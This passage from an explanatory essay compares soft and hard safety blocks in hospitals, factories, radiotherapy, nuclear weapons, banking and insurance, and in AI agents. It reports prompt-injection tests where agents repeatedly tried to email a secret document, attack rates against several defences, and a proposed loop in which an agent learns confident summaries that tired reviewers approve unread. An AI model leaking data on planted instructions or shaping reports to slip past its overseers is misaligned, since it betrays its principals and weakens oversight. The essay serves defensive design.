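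At that scale, the audit offers much less protection. If an auditor spent two minutes on one access for each of 50,000 records, the work would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year for one person. Checking a sample takes less time but can easily miss misuse. Suppose staff used 50 of 50,000 overrides to look up a neighbour out of curiosity. An auditor who checked 500 overrides at random would have only about a 40% chance of including even one of those 50. If the same 50 were among only 1,000 overrides, 500 random checks would include about 25 of them.

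So a hospital that wants a meaningful override has to keep it rare, mostly by improving the normal permissions. Rostad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in the log useful for this because they showed which legitimate needs those permissions failed to cover. The Belgian doctor's problem, for example, would disappear if doctors could open their own reports for some weeks after a shift.

The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* describes access that depends on a decision to treat the patient. A doctor's job title alone does not open the record, but the system can log the decision automatically in routine care. If that works well, a doctor who is already treating the patient does not need the override.

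The invoice firm may need an override too, perhaps to restore a damaged supplier database on a Sunday. The override should belong to a named person with a separate login, not to the agent, and expire after an hour or so. Having to type a reason may make a doctor hesitate, if only because a supervisor could ask about it later, but an agent can produce a plausible reason for every request almost instantly. Requiring reasons from the agent would do little to restrain it and would fill the log with text that nobody has time to check.

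### Rules in the prompt and checks outside the model

Credentials are good at enforcing simple limits, such as read-only access, but many company rules depend on circumstances. An airline may let its AI agent cancel bookings only for certain reasons, and ordinary credentials can't express that condition. Developers often put such rules in the prompt. The alternative is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. This is a modern version of Anderson's reference monitor.

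Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built such a program and compared it with written instructions. Their program intercepts each action an agent proposes, checks it against formal rules, and either lets it through or blocks it with an explanation. It also records which earlier messages and files could have influenced the action. This record makes it possible to enforce a rule such as

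$$\mathrm{ExternalSend}(a)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Tainted}(a)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{HasSecret}(a)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Deny}(a)$$

The agent may not send a message outside the organisation if the message could contain secrets and has been influenced by untrusted material. Suppose the agent reads a document from an unknown vendor, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email the vendor. The email depends on both sources, so the program blocks it. If the agent had opened only the vendor's document, the email could go out.

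An approval rule can use the same record. If an agent may read medical files only after a supervisor approves, the program checks the record for an approval that an authorised supervisor gave before the request. When several agents work together, one agent's message that "the supervisor agreed" therefore doesn't count as an approval.

Their best-known result comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They chose three airline tasks and three retail tasks, each likely to lead a model to break a particular rule. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. They ran each task five times in each setup with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This gave 90 trials with the policy in the prompt and 90 with the outside check and no policy in the prompt.

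Agents passed 43 trials (48%) with the policy in the prompt and 84 (93%) with the outside check. The difference was greatest in the two cancellation tasks, where the prompted agents passed 2 of 30 trials and the checked agents passed all 30.

Palumbo and colleagues describe the two percentages as rates of policy compliance, but they measure the share of trials the agent passed, and an agent can fail a trial without breaking a rule. All six failures with the outside check came from GPT-5.2, which made errors such as choosing the wrong payment method or leaving out a passenger. In one retail task, GPT-5.2 failed three times out of five in both versions, and the program blocked nothing. These failures were not violations, so the prompted agents probably complied somewhat more than 48% of the time.

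A later version of the work, in which the program is called FORGE, covers much more of the benchmark and other tests:

| Test | Rule in the prompt | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Six chosen customer-service tasks | 48% passed | 93% passed |
| All 50 airline tasks | 74.7% passed | 81.5% passed |
| All 114 retail tasks | 86.3% passed | 87.4% passed |
| Attempts to extract a secret document | 5 of 5 succeeded | 0 of 5 succeeded |
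| Unauthorised data requests in 15 drug-safety trials | 40 | 0 |
| Attacks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark | 14.1% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with no attack | 83.7% completed | 62.5% completed |

The improvement on the full set of customer-service tasks is much smaller, partly because most of those tasks give an agent no reason to break a rule, and partly because the agents with the check also had the policy in their prompts. The six-task result suggests how much a check helps in difficult cases, while the full benchmark is a better guide to the average effect. Both matter to a firm, because one bad transfer may cost far more than one bad cancellation.

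The secret-document test used a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, and only five trials. It tested prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent will read. A written warning against leaking data failed every time. In one configuration, the agent tried to send the email eight times, and the program blocked every attempt. The check did not change what the model attempted, but the document stayed inside the organisation. All the agents still completed an ordinary request to summarise a report and email it to a colleague.

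The drug-safety test is the closest to an approval requirement. In it, several agents studied the side effects of medicines, and rules set which of them could request data from the US Food and Drug Administration. The check stopped all the unauthorised requests, and the system still gave correct answers in all 15 trials. It took about 20% longer and cost about 22% more, mostly because blocked agents had to try something else. The check itself typically took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests.

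Palumbo and colleagues count a violation when an agent carries out an action that breaks the formal rules, and the program is built to block exactly those actions. The zeros in the table are therefore good evidence that the program works as designed, but weaker evidence that the formal rules capture everything the airline or hospital wanted. The pass rates are more informative on the second point, because the benchmark has its own criteria for success.

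As the bottom row shows, the prompt-only agents completed about 84 of every 100 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while the checked agents completed about 63. Some firms would not accept that loss in exchange for blocking most attacks. The result also depends heavily on how the rules are written. Under a stricter policy in the same test, only 33.2% of ordinary tasks succeeded.

Palumbo and colleagues cite similar results from two 2025 systems. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them, cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 41% to 2%. AgentSpec prevented over 90% of programming agents' unsafe actions. They also cite an evaluation of 12 published defences, many of which train a model to resist malicious text or use one to detect it. Determined attackers overcame all 12, with a success rate above 90% against most of them.

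Newer models may follow written rules better than the models in these tests, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest. If so, the check would block fewer actions and its measured benefit would shrink, though rare failures would still add up over thousands of actions.

### What the check has to cover

An outside check, like the bank's release rule, only works on actions that reach it. Palumbo and colleagues' program covers the standard ways agent software calls tools and makes web requests. If developers add another channel, they have to extend the check to it.

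Programming agents are harder to cover because they write and run other programs. Suppose a firm forbids its agent to change anything in the folder of approved invoices. A check on tool calls receives the request to run a script, but may not receive each change the script makes. Programs rely on the operating system to write files, so a check there can also cover the programs the agent starts.

*ActPlane* (2026) takes this approach. The system can block an action, stop the program responsible, or notify the agent. A refusal can include instructions on what to do first, such as running the tests before saving new code to the shared project. On its developers' own benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as several alternatives, including prompt filters and checks on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%. An independent test would be more convincing, but the low overhead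 suggests that speed is not a strong reason to leave this layer out.

ActPlane also lets an agent write rules for itself, as long as they do not weaken rules from a higher authority. For example, the firm can set the limits on invoices, and the agent can add a temporary rule that stops one of its helper programs from accessing a certain folder.

A check on the agent's computer is less suitable when the effect happens somewhere else. If the supplier database runs on a different server and other programs can also change it, the database should check the credential and the approval, so that the rule still holds when the firm replaces the agent, runs it on another machine, or connects a second one. A check closer to the agent is still useful for rules the database cannot apply, such as the rule about emails that untrusted documents may have influenced.

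The check also needs accurate facts. In the airline test, the program had to work out from the conversation why the customer wanted to cancel. If it identified the wrong reason, it would apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong result. Similarly, a program can establish a manager's approval much more easily from a signed record sent by the manager's device than from a chat message saying "looks fine".

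Somebody also has to translate the firm's policy into rules that software can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for moving enforcement out of the model, but notes that the resulting guarantees depend on the written policy being correct. Reliably turning ordinary language into formal rules is still an open problem. Suppose the handbook requires approval for "changes to supplier details", but the engineer writes a rule that covers only changes to existing account numbers. The software will then always let the agent add a new supplier without approval.

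Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement in the original policy has a formal rule, and that every formal rule has a basis in the original. The first check would reveal the missing rule about new suppliers. A language model can help with the translation, but its work needs the same review. Software can also search the formal rules for contradictions and show the conditions under which they would allow a sensitive action, such as changing an account number. The finance manager can then judge whether those conditions are right without reading any code.

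The firm can test these limits much as it would test the bank's rule with an unapproved payment. An engineer logs in to a copy of the database with the agent's credential and tries each forbidden change, including adding a supplier and editing the list of approvers. The engineer should repeat the test whenever somebody gives the agent a new tool or login, because either can restore a power the firm had removed.

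## Industrial machines and weapons: physical blocks and how often they fail

Maintenance workers in factories also test a block before they rely on it, because a machine that starts during a repair can crush the person working on it. The US rule for this work dates from *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The rule distinguishes a physical block from a warning and sets out when an employer may rely on the warning.

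### Locks and tags

In lockout, a mechanic who has to clear a jam from a metal press turns off the switch that connects the press to its power supply, padlocks it in the off position, and keeps the key. In tagout, the mechanic uses a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Operate" instead of a padlock. OSHA's current rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, defines the two in almost the same words, except that equipment under lockout "cannot be operated" until somebody removes the device, while equipment under tagout "may not be operated". A tag is a soft block, since a colleague who ignores it can turn the power back on. Employers must teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security.

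An employer must use tags if the switch has no place for a lock. If a lock fits, the employer must use one unless it can show that tags would be equally safe. To show this, it has to add another safeguard, such as taking the handle off a valve, so that a worker who overlooks the tag still cannot easily start the machine. Since January 1990, switches on new machines, and on old ones after a major repair, have had to accept a lock, so tags become harder to justify as employers replace their equipment.

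The lock also has to be on a device that isolates the machine from its energy, and OSHA does not count a push button or selector switch as one. A stop button only sends a signal to the machine's controls, and a fault in those controls could start the machine anyway. The approve button on the invoice firm's dashboard has a similar weakness, because the agent can send the payment without anyone pressing it.

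Cutting the power may not be enough either, because a raised part of the press can still fall and a compressed spring can still release. Workers have to release or restrain any stored energy, then verify that the machine is isolated before they begin. If several mechanics work on the press, each puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device and removes it when they stop, so the press cannot start until the last of them has finished.

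Normally only the worker who fitted a lock for their own safety may remove it. If that worker has gone home with the key, the employer can override this rule and have the lock removed under a documented procedure. The employer must check that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they start work again.

A lock does not make it impossible to start a machine. OSHA requires locks strong enough that removing them takes excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters, so a colleague with bolt cutters can still start the press. The lock also protects nobody if the mechanic forgets to fit it. At least once a year, an inspector who does not use the lockout procedure must check that workers follow it.

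With an interlock, the mechanic doesn't have to remember to cut the power. For example, a switch on the press door can cut the power whenever the door is open. Somebody still has to install and maintain the switch.

### Why physical controls rank higher

Safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US research institute for workplace safety, gives five levels in order of general effectiveness. For the jammed press, they could look like this:

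| Level | What it does | Example for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Change the process so that it needs no press |
| Substitution | Replaces it with something safer | Use a machine with less force |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from workers | A guard door with an interlock |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, and a rule to switch off first |
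| Personal protective equipment | Protects the worker's body | Gloves |

The first three levels rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Training and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors, which a tired worker may not make at the end of a shift. According to NIOSH, engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect several people.

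A padlock doesn't fit neatly into one level, because it physically blocks the machine but a worker has to attach it. A tag is closer to an administrative control.

The invoice firm could use the same ranking. Elimination would mean giving the agent no access to payments, so that it only drafts them for an employee to enter. The bank's hold on unapproved transfers is an engineering control, and the handbook rule is an administrative one. The ranking describes what usually works, but a badly designed interlock may protect people less than a well-trained crew would. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them and do not make the work harder.

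### Probability of failure on demand

Interlocks fail too. A switch can stick, or a wire can break. Engineers call an event in which a protective device has to act a demand, and the chance that the device does not act when needed its probability of failure on demand. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries, sort protective functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

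| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A chemical tank that would overflow once every two years if nobody stopped the inflow has a demand rate of $D = 0.5$ per year. If a protective measure fails with probability $P$ each time it is needed, the expected number of overflows per year is $D \times P$.

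Suppose the plant relies on a written rule that an operator must close the valve when the tank is nearly full, and the operator fails to do so 1 time in 10. The plant should then expect $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ overflows a year, or one in 20 years. If an interlock closes the valve instead and fails 5 times in 1,000, the figure is $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$, or one overflow in 400 years. This interlock would be at level 2. With both measures, and if they fail independently, the plant should expect

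$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.00025$$

overflows a year, or one in 4,000 years.

The last figure depends heavily on the two measures failing independently. The operator's screen and the interlock may take their readings from the same gauge. If that gauge sticks in 1 demand out of 1,000, both measures fail together on those demands, and the plant should expect an overflow about every 1,400 years, even if each measure's overall failure rate is unchanged. In the worst case, the operator fails every time the interlock does, perhaps because the operator relies on the interlock and has stopped watching. The rule then adds no protection, and the plant is back to one overflow in 400 years.

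The interlock's own figure depends on maintenance. A stuck valve usually goes unnoticed until somebody tests it or a demand occurs. If hidden faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ per year, and workers test and repair the device every $T$ years, it is faulty for roughly half an interval each time, so

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

One hidden fault per century and a test every year give the 0.005 in the example. If the plant tests the same device only every four years, the figure rises to 0.02, and the expected time between overflows falls from 400 years to 100.

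When engineers say such a device makes an overflow "impossible", they should mean that the probability is low, and they should state that probability and the conditions under which it holds. One overflow in 400 years may be acceptable for a single tank, but a company with 400 such tanks should expect one a year. Failures also become more frequent when a block is needed more often. If an AI agent submitted about 50 wrong transfers a year, a block that failed 5 times in 1,000 would let one through about every four years.

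This arithmetic works better for valves and switches than for software. A valve sticks at unpredictable times, but a program that is missing a check, such as a banking app that doesn't check for approval, fails every time somebody uses the gap. For software, IEC 61508 therefore mainly sets requirements on how to develop and test it.

Leveson (2017), an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Therac-25* that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw that leads to a serious loss, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. She writes that every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years had involved a probabilistic assessment that convinced decision makers that the accident could not occur. Accident reports are a biased sample, because a correct assessment does not lead to an investigation. But they do show that a very low probability estimate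 can convince decision makers and still be wrong.

Her alternative is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases its decisions on evidence that people can verify, such as measurements and tests, and excludes predicted probabilities. Before 1963 the Navy lost one submarine every three years on average. It has lost none covered by the programme in the 54 years since. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so chance is not a plausible explanation, although submarines and training also changed.

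A firm should therefore quote a failure rate only for parts that fail at random, or where it has enough experience to support the figure.

### The Therac-25

Leveson's examples come from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced physical blocks with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave massive overdoses to six known patients between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Only 11 of the machines were in use.

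The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a filter that evened out the radiation also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

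The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against this. The Therac-25 relied more on software, and AECL chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The Therac-20 had related software faults, but Leveson and Turner report that they injured nobody because the interlocks were still there. The two machines therefore allow a rough comparison of how similar software faults play out with and without full hardware protection.

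One of the faults involved timing. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered the wrong treatment type and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software kept using settings based on the first entry. The operator started the treatment shown on the screen and the machine delivered a different one, so the approval was not bound to the action, in the sense used for payments.

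The machine did stop when it detected certain problems, but the operator could often dismiss the stop. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P after each pause until the fifth pause locked the machine. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, while a typical single treatment is around 200.

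The operator was following standard practice. Pauses were common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most had no consequences for the patient. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make such faults end the treatment, which would have turned this soft block into a hard one for the operator. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. The clinic's consultant and the regulator also asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at that time.

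AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without justification, and left out programming errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, redesigned it, and claimed at least a 100,000-fold improvement, though it admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Four more patients later received overdoses.

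The eventual repairs included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner explain that this circuit works independently, so it protects against many hardware failures as well as software errors. A clinic in Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

Inspectors also examined AECL's software more closely. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that they found no way for the functions that spread the beam and select its energy to go wrong. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that they could not have high confidence in this result, so simpler interlocks that did not depend on the computer were added for those functions. Anderson's demand for a small, testable check was meant to prevent this difficulty in verifying complex code.

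### Guards that workers disable

A block can also fail because somebody removes or bypasses it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how often this happens in German metalworking and why. The full report, published by HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, draws on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from safety specialists and inspectors. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were bypassed, temporarily or permanently. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third.

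These are estimates by people who know the workplaces, and nobody counted the devices. The researchers considered a full count of the roughly 133,000 firms too expensive, and accident statistics did not record whether somebody had defeated a safeguard. People who teach or attend safety courses may also remember bad cases more easily than ordinary ones. Even half the estimated figure would be far above the failure rate of any of the four safety integrity levels.

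When asked why workers defeat these devices, respondents most often mentioned saving time. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output together made up 43% of the answers. Inspectors also examined 202 cases in factories. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly new.

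When workers had defeated a safeguard to run a machine automatically or set it up, some 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. For example, a mechanic who has to watch a tool move to adjust it cannot do so if opening the door stops the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) therefore recommends paying more attention to users' needs, so that they have less reason to defeat safeguards. In more than two-thirds of cases where workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic operation.

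The people who disabled the devices also thought them less important. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on average and operators at 2.53. A year without injury is only weak evidence that working without a guard is safe, because even if each operator has a risk of one accident in 20 years, about 95 out of 100 will get through a year unharmed.

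Managers often knew about the practice, and the firm tolerated it in almost 60% of the cases that inspectors examined. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown workers how to defeat the device, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or key.

A later survey suggests that the problem has continued. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the German accident insurers' present umbrella body, reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and the rest only for certain tasks. Fault-finding was the most common occasion, named by 63.3% of respondents.

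The surveys do not show that metalworking has improved, although 57.3% of the respondents thought that the practice had become less common. The 37% and 27.2% figures cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines across many industries. In wood and metal firms, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines.

DGUV found a strong link between management and the defeating of safeguards. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected in companies where managers tolerated the practice, against 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV gives accident rates of 36.8% and 17.9%, respectively. Managers who ignore disabled guards may also neglect other precautions, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference in accident rates comes from the guards. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks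 in Europe, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from manipulated safeguards, but only as what the total is "said to be".

Disabled guards can matter far more than faulty ones. Suppose that workers have permanently disabled 10% of the interlocks on a group of machines, and that the rest fail 5 times in 1,000. The average probability of failure on demand is then

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.1045$$

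With 0.5 demands a year, each machine would have an accident about every 19 years on average, slightly more often than with the operator's rule in the tank example. Interlocks that are ten times more reliable would extend this interval only to about 20 years, while halving the share of disabled interlocks would extend it to almost 37. A factory in this position should find out why workers disable the interlocks before it spends money on better ones.

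The surveys also show that workers defeat some types of block less often than others. In the later one, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which can stop a machine when somebody reaches into the danger area. DGUV says this is because workers find these devices less of a hindrance.

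Offices face the same pressure. If the bank's release rule delays urgent payments every week, somebody at the invoice firm will try to bypass it, perhaps by giving the agent the manager's login. That takes less than 12 minutes, and the bank would still receive approvals that look valid. The firm can reduce the temptation by appointing a deputy approver and applying the rule only to payments that justify the delay.

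### Nuclear weapons

Stopping an industrial press is nearly always safe, so its designers can make it stop whenever there is any doubt about safety. Nuclear weapons are a harder problem because commanders want them never to be used without authority and always to work when a legitimate order arrives. A measure that prevents unauthorized use can also make a weapon less likely to work when it is legitimately ordered.

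Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong step by the other. The written rule works only if people follow it. Designers of missile launch centres also built a version of the rule into the equipment, placing two key switches too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. Two officers who agreed to break the rules could still turn both.

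A permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began to introduce on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, deals with that possibility differently. It prevents the people who hold the weapon from arming it without the right code. Senior commanders keep the code and release it with an order, so the crew lack it until then, much as the invoice agent lacks the manager's signing key. The lock does not protect against somebody who has the code or against an unwise order from the commanders. If an attack destroyed the command centre or cut its communications, the crew might be unable to carry out a genuine order.

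Simple numbers show the conflict. Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to act without authority and a 1 in 50 chance of being unable to act when ordered, and that officers behave independently:

| Who has to act | Unauthorised use | Failure to carry out a real order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Both of two officers | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 25 |
| Any two of three officers | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 840 |

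Requiring a second officer makes unauthorised use a thousand times less likely but doubles the chance that an order fails. If any two of three officers can act, an order is far less likely to fail than with a single officer, and unauthorised use is still more than 300 times less likely. As with the tank, the figures for two and three officers assume that failures are independent, but a single forged order could deceive all three officers, and a single explosion could kill them all.

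Leveson recommends making it easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one. The lockbox on the press works this way, since any one mechanic can keep the power off but all of them have to remove their locks before it comes on. The principle is harder to apply where inaction is also dangerous. An AI agent that controls a hospital's power supply could harm patients by switching to the wrong generator or by waiting for approval while the power is out. Its designers would have to decide which error is worse before deciding how many people must approve the switch.

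## When a person approves without judging

The hospital could require two engineers to approve a switch to another generator. If both rely on the same outdated wiring diagram, the second approval adds nothing.

When an action is blocked until someone approves it, the enforcement point can check that an approval exists and, unless somebody has stolen a login or key, that an authorised person gave it. It cannot check whether that person judged well, as with the invoice that the manager approved without reading. People may still take the block to guarantee good judgement too.

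### Three approvals of one mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to send them about US$7.8 million in interest, but by mistake it also sent about US$894 million of its own money. This was the full principal of the loan, which Revlon did not have to repay until 2023.

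All three people who had to approve the payment did so, and the trial court's opinion of February 2021 explains their mistake. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to pay this interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Staff had to enter that account in three separate fields. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only one, and the two who reviewed it also believed that one was enough.

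The software did show a warning that money was about to leave the bank. But the interest was supposed to leave, and the warning didn't include an amount, so the staff saw nothing unexpected in it.

According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about US$385 million, while a group of hedge funds refused to return more than US$500 million. The trial court let the funds keep the money, but an appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, reports that by December 2022 Citibank had settled with all ten lenders still in dispute.

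The three approvals failed together because all three reviewers believed that one field was enough, just as the two protective measures at the chemical plant failed together because both relied on one stuck gauge. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

A better screen would probably have helped more than another approver. The reviewers approved a set of entries and had to work out for themselves what the bank would send. A line stating that US$894 million would go to outside accounts would have contradicted what they believed. They might still have approved the payment, just as Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" under a correct total in 2022. The bank could also have used software to block any payment to lenders that exceeded what the borrower had paid in. That check wouldn't have depended on anyone understanding the three fields.

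### A doctor's signature on every denial

The reviewers at Citibank were trying to get the payment right. An organisation can also arrange its work so that approvers have no real chance to judge.

Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna used software to check many such claims, comparing each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

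Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed about 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

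One of the rejected claims was for a US$350 vitamin D test, and the patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a denial.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) describes the process, known as PxDx, as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company as saying that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. In a court filing, Cigna (2025)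 denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The figures also don't show how many were wrong. If the list was medically sound, most of the denials may have been correct. But in that case, whoever wrote the list made the judgement, and the doctor only signed the denials.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* reports that the patients' insurance plans required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary, and that the judge rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to use an algorithm for this. Courthouse News notes that a judge at this stage decides only whether the claims are plausible. The parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and the schedule quoted in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026)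 set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Blocking denials that lacked a medical director's signature would have made no difference here because, according to ProPublica, every denial already had one. Cigna's software could instead have blocked batch signing or required the doctor to keep each file open for two minutes before signing. Either rule would have made careless signing slower and more expensive, though still possible.

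### How people check a machine's suggestion

People with the time and records to judge still tend to accept a machine's suggestions, even when they are wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. After ten images with correct ratings, the researchers showed 40 more, 12 of which had deliberately wrong ratings.

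When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that fell to about 20% among the least experienced, 25% among those with moderate experience and 46% among the most experienced. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study was small and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the exact percentages may not hold in a hospital and are even less likely to hold in an accounts department.

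Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem acceptable. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it. The systems he studied mostly produced scores and recommendations, whereas an AI agent can also ask its user to approve dozens of separate steps in an afternoon.

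*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper cites research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and are usually right.

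A high approval rate doesn't by itself show fatigue. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. To tell fatigue from careful review, a firm has to know how reviewers respond to the harmful requests.

In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) summarise Anthropic's research on how people use its agents. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to be changing from approving each step to supervising, which may be a sensible use of their attention, but it also means that many steps take effect without anyone's approval.

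### Overseers who lose the skill to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, over time, overseeing automation erodes the abilities a good overseer needs. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that as a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice at it, and so is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine fails. For example, an accountant who has matched invoices by hand for ten years may notice a wrong-looking bank account that a successor who has only ever approved the agent's matches might miss.

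They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent partly on whether users approve its proposals. Tired users approve short, confident summaries more readily than long ones full of caveats. Even if nobody intends it, the agent then learns to write short, confident summaries, which are easier to approve without thinking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for declining skills comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early studies, such as one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. People who approve agents' actions may plausibly lose skill over the years, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns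 results for the user to assess, while an agent acts, often faster than anyone can follow, and the user is expected to authorise its actions.

Their remedies are more immediately useful. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so it cannot influence them. Others include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from.

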